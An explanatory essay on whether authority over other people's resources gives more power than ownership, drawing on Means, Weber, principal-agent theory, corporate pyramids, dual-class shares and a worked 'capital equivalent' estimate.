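# Authority over other people's resources as a source of power greater than ownership

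## Owning resources and being entitled to direct them

Authority is a recognised standing to give orders that others carry out without bargaining over each one. A person with authority can direct the use of money, equipment and labour that belong to somebody else. Ownership is a legally protected interest in a resource, and it normally includes the right to decide how the resource is used and to keep what it yields. Economists, lawyers and sociologists have argued for about a century over how the two relate and which gives a person more power.

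A division manager who owns no part of her company but directs a budget of $100 million a year can open or close plants and assign several hundred people to work on a product she chooses. A man with $1 million of his own in the bank could cover less than four days of her budget. But he can lend his money to a cousin, gamble it away or leave it untouched for twenty years without owing anyone an explanation, while she would probably lose her job for doing any of that with the company's funds. An AI system that a company put in charge of staff and spending would be in roughly the manager's position, whether or not the law allowed it to own anything.

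### Interest, power and action

The man with $1 million owns his money, decides how to use it and spends it himself. Different people do each of these things with the manager's budget. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), the economist Gardiner Means gave an early account of this separation. He argued that economists, who then worked with two groups, owners and managers, needed three concepts: ownership, which is having interests in an enterprise; control, which is having powers over it; and management, which is acting within it.

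Means treats ownership as a position and management as an activity. An owner who pays no attention to his business still owns it, whereas a manager who did nothing would hardly deserve the title. An owner who hires a manager or gives him instructions is, to that extent, managing. Means divides ownership into two parts. One is interest, the owner's expectation that the enterprise will be run at least partly for his benefit, whether or not a court would enforce that expectation. The other is power over the enterprise. Economists had seldom distinguished the two because the same person usually has both. Means shows that they can be separated with the example of a legal minor who owns a business. The child has a large interest in the business but almost no power over it, while the guardian has great power over it but little interest in it.

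Means reserved the word "control" for the major powers, and in a corporation he generally attributed it to whoever can in fact choose the board of directors. By that test, the division manager controls nothing. But he granted that everyone from the president to the office boy has some control, and it is more useful here to use the word in this wider sense, to mean the power to decide in fact how a resource is used, whoever owns it. The manager has a good deal of that power within her division. Under corporate law, even people who own all of a company's shares do not own its assets. Henry Ford and his family held all the shares in the Ford Motor Company, yet Means pointed out that Ford could not strictly say he owned a single factory, because the company owned them.

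### Power and the probability of obedience

Power over an enterprise is of little use unless the people in it follow orders, and the sociologist Max Weber (1922) built his definitions around that fact in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. He defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out his own will even against resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Weber found this concept too broad for exact work, since almost any personal quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to impose his will. He added a narrower concept, *Herrschaft* ("imperative control" in Talcott Parsons's translation), which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content.

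Both the group receiving an order and the content of the order matter. The manager can be nearly sure that her purchasing department will switch steel suppliers when she orders it to. She can be much less sure that it will paint her house, and another company's purchasing department will ignore her orders. Money can get a wider range of people to do a wider range of things, but only if they accept the offer.

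Weber separated authority from other kinds of advantage by asking whether people obey an order because it is an order. A monopolist who can dictate terms to his customers has power over them but no authority. The same is true of a big bank that forces other banks into a cartel. If the bank's managers could give the other banks instructions, count on obedience regardless of their content, and supervise the result, Weber would call that authority. He admitted that the line is not sharp, since there are many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery. A free contract can also create authority. An employee who signs one submits to the employer's rules about the work, much as a vassal who freely swore fealty submitted to his lord. A court may enforce the employee's claim to wages, but that claim gives him no authority over the employer.

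Much of the manager's advantage over the man with $1 million comes from her authority over staff. He can acquire authority too, by hiring people, but he has to reach an agreement with each of them and pay them with his own money. The manager's staff made their agreements with the company, many of them before she arrived, and the company pays them. They may also have reasons besides pay to obey her. Weber thought that a following based on material interest alone is unstable, and he added another basis for obedience, a belief in the legitimacy of the person giving orders, which may rest on legal, traditional or charismatic grounds.

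The manager can have *Herrschaft*, which concerns whether people obey, without *Macht*, which concerns whether someone's own will prevails. If she spends the whole $100 million exactly as the owners would wish, her staff may obey her in everything, but the owners' will prevails. She has power of her own only to the extent that she can direct the budget towards ends she has chosen.

### Acting for someone else

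Economists study this problem as the relation between principal and agent. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines the relation as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service on the principal's behalf and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. If both parties pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling list incentive pay, budget restrictions, operating rules and inspection as ways for the principal to limit this divergence. The agent can also spend money to guarantee good conduct, which they call bonding. These measures cost money and rarely eliminate the divergence, and the loss the principal still suffers is the "residual loss".

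Jensen and Meckling note in a footnote that where monitoring and bonding cost anything, a corporate manager ends up with some resources that he can devote, within limits, to his own preferences. His subordinates can do the same at his expense, because he cannot supervise them perfectly either. The article opens with a passage from Adam Smith, who in 1776 doubted that company directors would watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling find the same problem in universities, co-operatives, unions and government bureaus.

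Discretion is the share of the resources under a person's or organization's direction that they can use for purposes they choose. It differs from formal authority, which is the right to decide granted by law, contract or charter. Discretion also depends on how closely superiors check decisions, and they may check everything done by a manager with broad formal authority while leaving one with narrow authority unchecked.

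### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that authority is a source of power greater than ownership has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that holders of authority often direct more resources than they own. This can be expressed as leverage, the value of the resources a holder directs divided by the value of those it owns. A holder that directs exactly what it owns has a leverage of 1. If the division manager owned $500,000, her leverage would be 200. She owns nothing in the example, so the ratio has no finite value, which is one reason to be cautious about treating it as a measure of power.

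The strong form of the claim is that authority over capital is a better source of power than owning an equal amount of it. On this view, a person entitled to direct $100 million can bring about more of what she wants than a person who owns $100 million.

Comparing the total resources that office-holders direct with what they own is enough to establish the weak form. This comparison does not test the strong form, because two managers with the same budget can differ entirely in how far they can use it for their own purposes. If the manager can steer 1 per cent of her budget in this way, she has the use of $1 million, as much as the man has in the bank, every year she keeps the post. If she can steer only a tenth of 1 per cent, she needs ten years to match him.

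So testing the strong form requires estimating her discretion, compliance (the share of her orders that subordinates carry out) and how long she is likely to stay. One could then try to work out her capital equivalent, the amount of her own money she would need to bring about what her authority lets her bring about. The strong form is true of her only if that amount exceeds the value of the resources she directs.

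This condition is demanding and looks false at first, since someone who owned the same resources outright could do nearly everything the manager can do and much more. It is still worth testing because her post comes with a working organisation, which a rich newcomer would have to assemble, and because some public offices carry powers that money cannot lawfully buy, such as a judge's power to send a person to prison.

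The 1998 economics article *Power in a Theory of the Firm* compares two ways for a firm to give power to the people who work with it: letting them own assets, or regulating their access to critical resources. Access can create better incentives, because the power it brings depends more closely on a person having made the right investment, and because ownership can discourage people from specialising. This argument doesn't establish the strong form, because it leaves open whether a person with access ends up with more power than an owner.

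### Ownership as authority over assets

Some economists would object to comparing ownership with control. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, don't distinguish between the two, and come close to defining ownership as the power to exercise control. They argue that a contract can grant specific rights over an asset, such as the use of a machine on certain days, but that listing every use in every possible circumstance would cost too much. Somebody must therefore decide whatever the contract leaves out. Grossman and Hart call the power to do so the residual rights of control, and they treat whoever holds these rights as the asset's owner.

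Their example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells better than expected, and the publisher wants another print run. The contract does not mention one, so the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Even if the two sides agree on the extra copies, the printer gets a larger share of the gain because he could have refused. In a corporation, on the same account, the shareholders as a group have control and delegate it to the board. The division manager's authority would then be a delegated part of the owners' rights, so it would be odd to ask whether it is greater than those rights.

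Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extend the argument from things to people. They reduce ownership to the right to exclude others from an asset, and show that this right can still give the owner influence over people who need the asset for their work. In their example, a yacht has a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. For a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to this customer and nothing to anyone else, and he can practise it only on this yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An even split would leave him 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and has no part in the bargaining, so the chef gets 120 and learns it. The customer's ownership of the yacht thus leads the chef to act in the customer's interest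 without being ordered to.

The philosopher Morris Cohen (1927) had already made a broader version of the point in *Property and Sovereignty*. He argued that a property right is a relation between the owner and other people, and that its essence is that they need the owner's consent to use the thing. If they need it to live, the owner can make them do what he wants. Cohen compared the steelworker who needs a job with the medieval subject who accepted a lord, and concluded that dominion over things is also rule over people.

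These arguments establish that ownership can carry power over others, but how much depends on how badly the others need what is owned. Hart and Moore's example works because no other yachts are cruising nearby, and Cohen says the owner has power over his neighbours only to the extent that they need what he owns. Hardly anyone depends on the $1 million in the man's bank account. He can use it to buy people's consent, but they can take somebody else's offer instead.

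A person who exercises an owner's rights need not own the asset. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objected that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. In practice the modern firm owns nearly all the productive assets it uses, and its employees, including managers, rarely own any. Van den Steen (2010), in *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, offers a model in which this concentration of assets in the firm, together with pay that depends only weakly on results, gives the manager authority over the other employees. The firm's ownership thus helps explain her authority, but she need not own anything herself, which is all the weak form requires. Grossman and Hart's objection is a more serious problem for the strong form, because its defenders must explain how delegated rights could be worth more to their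 holder than full ones.

A manager also receives only some of the rights that make up ownership. The legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed eleven standard incidents of ownership in 1961, as *Ownership and Possession* recounts. The division manager has one of these, the right to manage, and some right to use what she manages. She has no right to the income or the capital, she cannot leave her division to her children, and her hold on it lacks the security and unlimited duration that Honoré ascribed to an owner's. Hart and Moore themselves separate the right to decide what happens to an asset from the right to its profits, and remark that the two often go together but need not.

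The manager's residual rights are also weaker than an owner's. Grossman and Hart quote the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, for whom an owner is "accountable to no one". If the printer refuses a second run that the contract does not cover, the publisher can offer him more money or look for another press. The manager's superiors, however, can reverse her decision on a matter that her instructions do not cover without buying her consent.

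## How much more a position commands than its holder owns

Some people own a small part of a business but control all of it, which puts them between the division manager, who owns none of what she directs, and a sole owner. Their leverage, the ratio of what they control to what they own, is the easiest kind to calculate because both amounts are sums of money.

### Chains of holding companies

A holding company is a company whose main assets are shares in other companies. Suppose that an investor owns 51 per cent of company A. The only asset of A is 51 per cent of company B, and the only asset of B is 51 per cent of company C, which runs a railway. The investor chooses A's board. That board casts A's votes in B and so chooses B's board, which chooses C's in the same way. The investor therefore controls the railway about as fully as a sole owner would, but is entitled to only 51 per cent of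 51 per cent of 51 per cent of it:

0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.133, or 13.3 per cent

If someone owns a share *s* of the first company in a chain of *n* companies, and each company owns the same share of the next, that person's stake in the last one is *s*ⁿ. If the shares differ, the stake is their product. Leverage is 1 divided by the stake, or 7.5 for the three companies here. With five companies, the stake falls to 3.5 per cent and the leverage rises to 29.

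This assumes that each company raised all its money by selling voting shares. Companies can also borrow or sell non-voting shares, and neither the lenders nor the holders of those shares elect the board. If voting shares supply only a fraction *v* of each company's capital, the investor needs to put up only *s* × *v* of that capital, and the stake in the assets at the end of the chain is (*s* × *v*)ⁿ. If half the capital at every level comes from bonds and non-voting shares, the stake is 1.7 per cent with three companies and about 0.1 per cent with five, which is a leverage of more than 900. Unlike non-voting shares, bonds can threaten the investor's control. Means noted that when a company is in financial trouble, a committee of its bondholders may end up controlling it.

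The investor may not need 51 per cent either. Economists call this kind of structure a pyramid, and Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013) write in *The Great Pyramids of America* that 20 per cent of a company is often enough to control it, because small shareholders seldom vote. In a chain of three companies, each held at 20 per cent, the investor can control the last with a stake of 0.8 per cent, which is a leverage of 125 without borrowing.

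The Van Sweringen brothers used all of these methods to assemble a railway system that ran nearly from coast to coast. At the beginning of 1930, by Means's account, they controlled eight major railroads with combined assets of over $2 billion through an investment of less than $20 million, a leverage of more than 100. From the top of the pyramid to the bottom, their money made up 51 per cent of the capital of the General Securities Corporation, 8 per cent of Alleghany's, 4 per cent of the Chesapeake Corporation's, less than 1 per cent of the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway's, and a quarter of 1 per cent of the Hocking Valley Railway's. If each of the five companies had been held at 51 per cent in a simple chain, the brothers' stake in the Hocking Valley would have been about fourteen times as large. Their share fell most steeply at Alleghany, which they controlled with a large minority of the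 shares.

Kandel and colleagues found more than 50 large pyramids in the United States in the 1930s and 1940s, which included about half of the country's largest manufacturers, but only a few small ones in 1950. They attribute the decline to the combined effect of several laws and taxes. One was a tax on dividends between companies, which a long chain had to pay at every level. A parent company could avoid it by holding more than 85 per cent of its subsidiary, and many parents raised their holdings to that level. This removed most of the benefit of a pyramid, since an investor who holds 85 per cent at each of three levels owns 61 per cent of the last company, for a leverage of only 1.6. Pyramids survived elsewhere. In Canada in the 1990s, a branch of the Bronfman family controlled one that contained over 500 companies in sixteen tiers.

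### Votes without shares

An investor can get similar leverage from a single company if most of its shares carry no votes. After the car maker Dodge Brothers issued non-voting common shares in 1925, only a fifth of its common shares and none of its preferred shares carried a vote for directors. The investment bank Dillon Read controlled the company, which was worth $130 million, through 250,001 of the voting shares, which had cost less than $2.25 million. That is a leverage of about 58, nearly as much as that of the three-company chain with half its capital in bonds and non-voting shares.

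Another method was to give the controlling group cheap shares with extra votes. In 1929 the utility company Cities Service sold a million preferred shares with a face value of $1 each to H. L. Doherty & Co. Each carried one vote, while a common share carried a twentieth of a vote. Together they had 27 per cent of the votes, and several hundred thousand people held the rest. Means concluded that Doherty had virtual control of about $1 billion in assets for $1 million, which would be a leverage of 1,000.

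But 27 per cent of the votes gives control only while the other shareholders remain scattered and quiet. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 per cent of the voting shares in Standard Oil of Indiana and had substantially controlled it for years. When he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and would not let him use the company's system for collecting shareholders' votes for the annual election in March 1929. Rockefeller had to canvass the shareholders at his own expense. Four days before the election both sides reportedly claimed a majority, and he won with 65 per cent of the votes cast. His leverage, measured on the company's shares, was about 7 throughout, although for two months it was uncertain whether he controlled the company.

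Some people have controlled companies in which they owned hardly any shares. In a voting trust, shareholders hand their votes to trustees but keep the right to dividends, and the trustees need not own any shares. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad used a voting trust to keep control of the Pennroad Corporation, a new $90 million company that they invited the railroad's shareholders to fund.

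The Pennsylvania Railroad had no large shareholder. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder, a savings association for the railroad's employees, held 0.34 per cent of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent. No director or officer held as much as a tenth of 1 per cent. Means attributed control of such companies to the managers, who could largely choose their own successors.

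Even a fairly large holding might not get its owner a voice in such a company. Lipartito and Morii, in *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*, describe how the financier Clarence Mackay bought about 5 per cent of the telephone company AT&T between 1905 and 1907. He owned four times as much as the next largest shareholder and asked for representation on the board. The company's president replied that directors had a duty to all the shareholders and that it would be unwise to give any one holding a seat. The directors and officers owned about 2 per cent between them, but the directors also voted the 36 per cent of the stock held in the company's treasury.

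### The 200 largest companies

To find out how common these arrangements were, Means classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929. They were 42 railroads, 52 utilities and 106 industrial companies, and they held nearly half the assets of non-financial corporations. Where one company controlled another, he looked for whoever controlled the first.

| Who had ultimate control | Share of companies | Share of assets |
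|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Holders using a legal device, such as a pyramid or voting trust | 21% | 22% |
| Holders of a large minority of the shares | 23% | 14% |
| Holders of a majority of the shares | 5% | 2% |
| Owners of about 80% of the shares or more | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | negligible |

People who owned at least half of a company's shares controlled only 11 per cent of the companies and 6 per cent of the assets. Ownership and control had separated most among the railroads, where managers or pyramid builders controlled 80 per cent of the companies and 94 per cent of the assets. Managers and users of legal devices controlled 54 per cent of the industrial companies, with 57 per cent of the assets.

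Means admitted that some of these percentages rested on careful guesses. He had reasonably reliable information about nearly two-thirds of the companies, and for some of the rest he relied on what people on Wall Street generally believed. He drew the line between minority control and management control at roughly 20 per cent of the votes.

Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle published the figures in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), and most later writers accepted that the owners of large American companies had lost control of them. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, point out that Berle and Means had direct evidence for only 21 of the 88 or so companies they classed as management-controlled. In those 21, nobody held as much as 20 per cent of the shares. For the rest, Berle and Means either presumed that the managers were in control or traced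 control to the managers of another company with a large block of shares.

The matter remained in dispute after better data appeared. In 1940 a government inquiry, the Temporary National Economic Committee, published the holdings of the twenty largest shareholders in each of the 200 biggest companies, and it found a controlling group of owners in all but 61. Five years later the economist Robert Gordon reinterpreted the same figures. He set aside 24 companies that other corporations controlled outright and concluded that share ownership gave a small, compact group control in probably less than a third of the remaining 176. He doubted that many of the committee's controlling groups had control, because they held less than 30 per cent, often divided between two or more families or corporations.

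Much of the disagreement comes from how large a shareholding must be to count as control. Robert Larner set the figure at 10 per cent and found no controlling owner in 169 of the 200 largest companies of 1963. Lawrence Pedersen and William Tabb set it at 5 per cent and found a single holder of that size in 64 per cent of 597 large companies in 1970. Another study that Cheffins and Bank discuss applied two thresholds to 3,607 listed companies in the 1990s. Somebody held at least a tenth of the shares in 60 per cent of them, but at least a fifth in only 28 per cent.

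Company size also matters, since small companies more often have a large shareholder. Clifford Holderness, who called dispersed ownership in America a myth, found a holder of at least 5 per cent in 96 per cent of a random sample of 375 listed companies. Marco Becht, however, found no such holder in about half of 1,309 companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Cheffins and Bank doubt that size can explain the difference, and they think Holderness's figure is too high. In their view, ownership and control were never completely separate, but the separation is still the right starting point for thinking about large American companies.

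This dispute is mostly about who has the leverage. A family that controls a company with 20 per cent of its shares directs five times what it owns, while managers who control a company may direct hundreds of times what they own. The weak form of the claim, that people in authority often direct more than they own, is true in either case. Lipartito and Morii add that economists came to read Berle and Means's book mainly as a study of conflict between owners and managers, although Berle and Means were more concerned with power. They argue that Berle and Means defined a manager as anyone who could set a corporation's policy.

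### Founders and index funds today

Shares with extra votes are now a common way for company founders to keep control. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He has about 61 per cent of the votes, according to a filing by the Illinois state treasurer published by ICCR (2026), but roughly 13 per cent of the stock, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

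The numbers from Meta's annual meeting in May fit this. Meta (2026) reported that 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were present, carrying 92.19 per cent of all votes. This implies about 5.6 billion votes in total. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* attributes 3.4 billion of them to Zuckerberg. A shareholder proposal on the two classes of stock got 26.5 per cent of the vote. Zuckerberg presumably voted against it, in which case more than three-quarters of the other votes cast were in favour.

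On these figures Zuckerberg's leverage is between 7 and 8, about the same as that of an investor at the top of a chain of three companies, each held at 51 per cent by the owner above it. The highest leverage possible with ten-vote shares is about 11, because someone who held all of them would need just over one-eleventh of the stock to have a majority of the votes.

Elon Musk has less leverage at SpaceX than Doherty had at Cities Service, but he would be very hard to remove. He held 85.1 per cent of the votes when the company published its plans to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Critics of the plan calculated that after the sale he would have 79 per cent of the votes with 42 per cent of the equity, a leverage of 2.4, according to a letter described by Fortune (2026). Only the holders of Class B shares could dismiss him as chief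 executive or chairman, and he controls those votes. Doherty, with a leverage of 1,000, could have lost control of Cities Service if enough of its other shareholders had combined against him.

Index funds buy shares to match a stock market index, and their managers usually vote those shares on behalf of investors. Suppose a management company with $50 billion of its own holds $5 trillion of shares for its clients. Its leverage is 100, roughly that of the Van Sweringens. But the brothers could select the boards that ran their railroads, while the fund manager can only vote its clients' shares. It has to buy whatever is in the index and cannot sell a company's shares because it dislikes how the company is run.

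Fund managers could have considerable influence over companies if they combined those votes. By 2008, mutual funds, pension funds and insurers owned 47 per cent of American corporate equity, up from 18 per cent in 1970. Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, accepts that large institutions could in theory join forces to put a company's executives on the defensive, but thinks they mostly remain passive. He thinks the growth of index funds reinforces this, because the funds compete by being simple and charging low fees.

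In 1968 a congressional subcommittee examined the shares that 49 large banks held in trust for customers. In nearly a third of 650 big companies, one of these banks held at least 5 per cent. Cheffins and Bank find little support for some writers' conclusion that bankers had come to control American industry. Banks that disliked a company's management generally sold their shares. A bank that used its customers' shares to win business for itself risked a lawsuit, and many banks had internal rules that kept their holdings below 10 per cent.

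### Why the ratio fails for office-holders

A director of the Pennsylvania Railroad who owned a tenth of 1 per cent of its stock would have had a leverage of 1,000, measured on the stock. If he had sold half his shares, his leverage would have doubled, but his seat and vote on the board would have stayed the same. If he had sold the rest, his leverage would have had no finite value. When a person's control comes from an office, leverage mostly reflects how few shares he owns.

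Leverage is a poor measure of power even when it counts all of a person's wealth, including what she has outside the company. If the division manager, with her budget of $100 million a year, had savings of $5,000, her leverage would be 20,000. A successor who had inherited $5 million would have a leverage of 20 in the same job, but the first manager would not have been a thousand times as powerful.

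The index-fund manager's case shows another problem with leverage as a measure of power. It counts every dollar under a holder's direction equally, whether the holder can choose how to use it or must follow instructions. A clerk who sends out $1 billion in pensions each year has enormous leverage but almost no power, because the law determines who receives the money and how much.

### The capital equivalent

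A more useful measure would leave out what the holder owns and estimate what the post lets her do. The capital equivalent does this, and a rough figure for it is the product of four quantities:

capital equivalent = resources assigned × discretion × compliance × share of the planning period in post

The planning period is the time over which she pursues some aim, and the resources assigned are everything the post's holder would direct during that time. Her discretion over them depends on how closely the owners check on her, and compliance depends on why her subordinates obey. The last quantity accounts for the chance that she loses or leaves the post before the period ends.

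Take a planning period of five years, during which the division manager's post directs $500 million. Suppose that she can steer 1 per cent of it, that her staff carry out 90 per cent of her orders, and that she can expect to stay for three of the five years:

$500 million × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.6 = $2.7 million

On these assumptions she can do nearly three times as much as the man with $1 million in the bank. If her superiors checked her spending more closely, so that she could steer only 0.1 per cent of it, her capital equivalent would be $270,000, about a quarter of what he has.

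The formula is useful mainly for laying out the guesses behind any claim about how powerful a post is. It is not an established law, and small changes in those guesses can reverse the result.

Multiplying the four quantities also treats them as independent, which they usually aren't. Suppose the manager becomes bolder and steers 5 per cent of her budget to her own ends, and the owners notice and dismiss her after six months. Her capital equivalent falls to $2.25 million, less than if she had taken 1 per cent and stayed for three years. Staff who carry out nearly every routine order might also refuse half of those that serve her own ends, because they seem to have nothing to do with the company. The compliance figure should therefore be the rate for these orders. At 50 per cent, her $2.7 million becomes $1.5 million.

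The same calculation gives much larger sums for a founder. Meta (2026) reported costs and expenses of $33.4 billion for the first three months of the year. If Zuckerberg could direct 1 per cent of that to his own ends, he would have the use of $334 million in a single quarter. He can also expect to keep his post, because he has a majority of the votes. His shares are worth far more. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) puts Meta's market value at $1.5 trillion, which would make his 13 per cent stake worth nearly $200 billion. But he cannot spend that wealth freely and keep his position, because he would lose his majority if he sold enough of the shares.

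The formula is biased against the strong form of the claim, that authority over capital is worth more than owning the same amount. Discretion, compliance and the share of time in post cannot exceed 1, so if the assigned resources are valued at the size of the budget, the capital equivalent can never exceed the budget. The strong form is then false by arithmetic. A fair test has to value the resources at what an outsider would pay to assemble them, including the cost of recruiting the staff and getting them to work together.

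This can support the strong form only if the organisation would be very expensive to copy. With the figures used for the division manager, the last three quantities multiply to 0.0054, so for the strong form to hold, an outsider would have to pay more than 185 times her budget to reproduce what she directs. Even if she had complete discretion over the money, the outsider's cost would have to be nearly twice the budget. The capital equivalent is undefined for powers that nobody can lawfully buy, such as a judge's, because there is no price to put into the formula.

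### The same sum, or a sum as hard to get

People who compare authority with "equivalent" capital may mean the same sum, comparing a manager who directs $100 million with someone who owns $100 million. They may also mean a sum that is as hard to obtain as the manager's position.

Whether a position gives its holder more power than ownership would can depend on how much wealth it is compared with. Suppose that the division manager worked for twenty years to get her post, and that the same effort in a business of her own would have made her $2 million. Her capital equivalent is $2.7 million, so if she wanted to bring things about, she was right to seek the post. But $2.7 million is only about half of 1 per cent of the $500 million that the post directs over the five years, and somebody who owned $500 million could do far more than she can.

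The strong form uses the first meaning, but much of its appeal seems to come from the second, because we can easily think of people who rose to run a large organisation but struggle to imagine them personally earning what it is worth. Both comparisons are legitimate, but evidence for one does not support the other.

The Van Sweringens paid less than $20 million for control of over $2 billion in railroad assets. It is hard to think of another use of the money that would have let them direct so much. But they were in a weaker position than someone who owned $2 billion of railroads outright, because more than 99 per cent of the money invested in the system came from other people, who had claims to interest and dividends.

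Most posts have no purchase price, so the second sum is usually a guess, and it varies from person to person. An heir may have $100 million at twenty-one and never persuade a company to let him run a division. A capable executive with no family money may run a division at forty but could not save $100 million in several lifetimes.

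## Why subordinates carry out orders

The calculation of the division manager's capital equivalent assumed that her staff carry out 90 per cent of her orders. She doesn't pay them with her own money, and she could not force a thousand people to obey. Sociologists and economists explain the staff's obedience in several ways, which differ on how much it takes to maintain and how suddenly it can end.

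### Interest and duty

Weber denied that a big bank has authority over firms that merely accept its terms. In an older part of *Economy and Society*, the source of his definitions, he had called both the bank's kind of power and authority domination, and placed them at opposite ends of a scale. Lecture slides by the sociologist Anna Schwarz describe the first as domination through a constellation of interests, especially a monopoly, and the second as domination through authority, which combines a power to command with a duty to obey regardless of the interests of the people involved.

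A purchasing clerk who thinks the division manager has picked the wrong steel supplier buys from that supplier anyway, because choosing suppliers is the manager's job. This is what Weber meant by obeying an order because it is an order, whatever one thinks of its content. A manufacturer whose bank will renew his loan only if he sells one of his factories complies for a different reason. He sells because he calculates that he would lose more without the loan. If another bank offers him the money without that condition, he can keep the factory without breaking any obligation.

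Few people obey from duty alone. Weber lists material interest, habit, affection and ideals among the motives of a leader's staff, and he grants that people may fake loyalty to get ahead or submit because they are helpless. But he thought that every system of authority also tries to make people believe it is legitimate.

Power in Weber's broad sense does not need this belief. Anter points out in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber* that a ruler whose subjects hate him keeps his power as long as he has a chance of getting his way, whereas rulership, Anter's word for *Herrschaft*, requires consent. He also stresses that both are matters of degree, and compliance is one way to measure them.

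### Three grounds of legitimacy

Most of the manager's authority is legal in Weber's sense. Her staff believe that the company's rules are valid and entitle her to give certain orders. They owe obedience to the rules rather than to her, so they have to obey her only as far as the rules require. If she left for a competitor, her former staff would have no reason to follow her instructions, and her successor could start giving orders at once.

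Traditional authority rests on a belief that long-standing customs are sacred. People owe a traditional chief personal loyalty, within limits that custom sets. Treiber (2022), in *On the Critique of Ivan Szelenyi’s Reception of Max Weber’s Sociology*, writes that tradition binds the ruler but also leaves him some freedom to act as he likes, because his subjects' reverence for him has no clear limit. A ruler who takes this freedom too far may provoke a revolt in the name of the old customs, as German lords did in the Peasants' War of 1525.

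Charismatic authority comes from followers' belief that their leader has exceptional gifts. In its pure form it allows the widest range of orders, since the leader can impose obligations not found in any rule or custom. His followers have no salaries, ranks or fixed duties. This kind of authority is the least secure, because the leader must keep proving his gifts. Weber notes that a Chinese emperor had to do public penance after a drought or flood, and that such misfortunes could even force him to abdicate.

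Weber briefly considered a fourth ground, the will of the ruled. According to a newspaper report that Treiber discusses, Weber told an audience in Vienna in 1917 that the Western state had gradually developed a kind of rule whose legitimacy came, at least officially, from that will. He later treated this kind of rule as a reworking of charisma, in which followers no longer have a duty to recognise their leader but elect him.

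Subordinates usually obey for more than one reason. A founder who runs a company may have the legal right to give orders and a reputation among the staff for never being wrong. If he retires, his successor gets the legal right but not the reputation, and may meet more resistance to the same orders.

### The official who owns nothing

In Weber's pure type of legal authority, officials do not own the equipment, buildings or money they work with. The organisation provides them, and officials have to account for their use. The organisation also keeps its property separate from the officials' own and its offices separate from their homes. Officials cannot treat their posts as possessions either. Some judges and other officials have a right to keep their posts, but the right is usually meant to protect their independence.

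Earlier rulers often had to govern through people who owned the resources they used. Treiber explains that in Weber's estate-based form of traditional rule, a ruler rewarded his administrators with their own rights to rule. Under feudalism, these rights took the form of fiefs, which a family could inherit. A lord with his own land, revenue and armed men could defy the king and still have an army, whereas a division manager who defies her board can lose her job and, with it, control of everything she managed.

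Owners can put $100 million a year under the direction of a manager with no stake in the company, partly because she cannot easily leave with the money or pass it to her children. If she owned the plants, giving her the budget would be much riskier for the owners. Her lack of a stake makes her leverage infinite and also makes it safer to trust her with the post.

### What obedience would cost without legitimacy

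Suppose the manager's division employs 1,000 people at $60,000 a year each, and each receives five orders a day on 250 working days. That is 1.25 million orders a year. The company pays the wages in every case below, so they don't affect the comparison.

If no one accepted a general duty to obey, the manager could try to buy each act separately. At five minutes of haggling per order, this would take about 104,000 hours. She would need 52 full-time negotiators, each working 2,000 hours a year, at a total cost of $3.1 million, and her staff would lose the same number of hours. She would also have to pay whatever price each employee asked.

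She could use threats instead. Suppose an employee who ignores an order saves effort he values at $10 but loses $200 if an inspector catches him. He will obey only if the chance of being caught is at least 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of $200 is $10. Inspectors would therefore have to check 62,500 orders a year. If each check takes half an hour, she would need sixteen inspectors, at a cost of $960,000. The inspectors must obey orders too, so somebody would have to check on them.

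Now suppose that 900 of the employees carry out orders because they think the manager is entitled to give them. If she knows who the other 100 are, she needs only two inspectors and saves $840,000 a year compared with inspecting everybody. If she doesn't know, she can dismiss all the inspectors and have at most a tenth of her orders ignored, or keep all sixteen and save nothing. In practice the 900 are likely to help her, because people who think an order is binding tend to resent a colleague who ignores it, and some will complain to the colleague or to the manager.

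The saving therefore depends on how well the manager can tell willing staff from unwilling ones, and the figures are only illustrative. But the reason for the saving is general. A manager who relies on payments or threats needs one for each new order, whereas staff who believe she is entitled to give orders have a reason to follow any order within her remit, including unforeseen ones. Treiber notes that Weber called legitimacy a *superadditum*, an addition to the other reasons for obeying that makes rule far more stable.

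### The area of acceptance

An employee can also agree to obey orders before knowing what they will be, in exchange for a wage. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares this arrangement with a sales contract, in which the worker promises a definite act for a definite price. Under an employment contract, he accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the act later from an agreed set, which Simon called the area of acceptance.

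In Simon's model, each possible act has a value for the employer and imposes a burden on the worker. Both know the burdens when they make the contract, but the employer does not yet know which act will be most valuable. An employment contract is then attractive if the employer expects to gain a good deal from waiting to choose, and if the worker either does not care much which act within the agreed area the employer chooses or receives enough extra pay to make up for the more burdensome ones.

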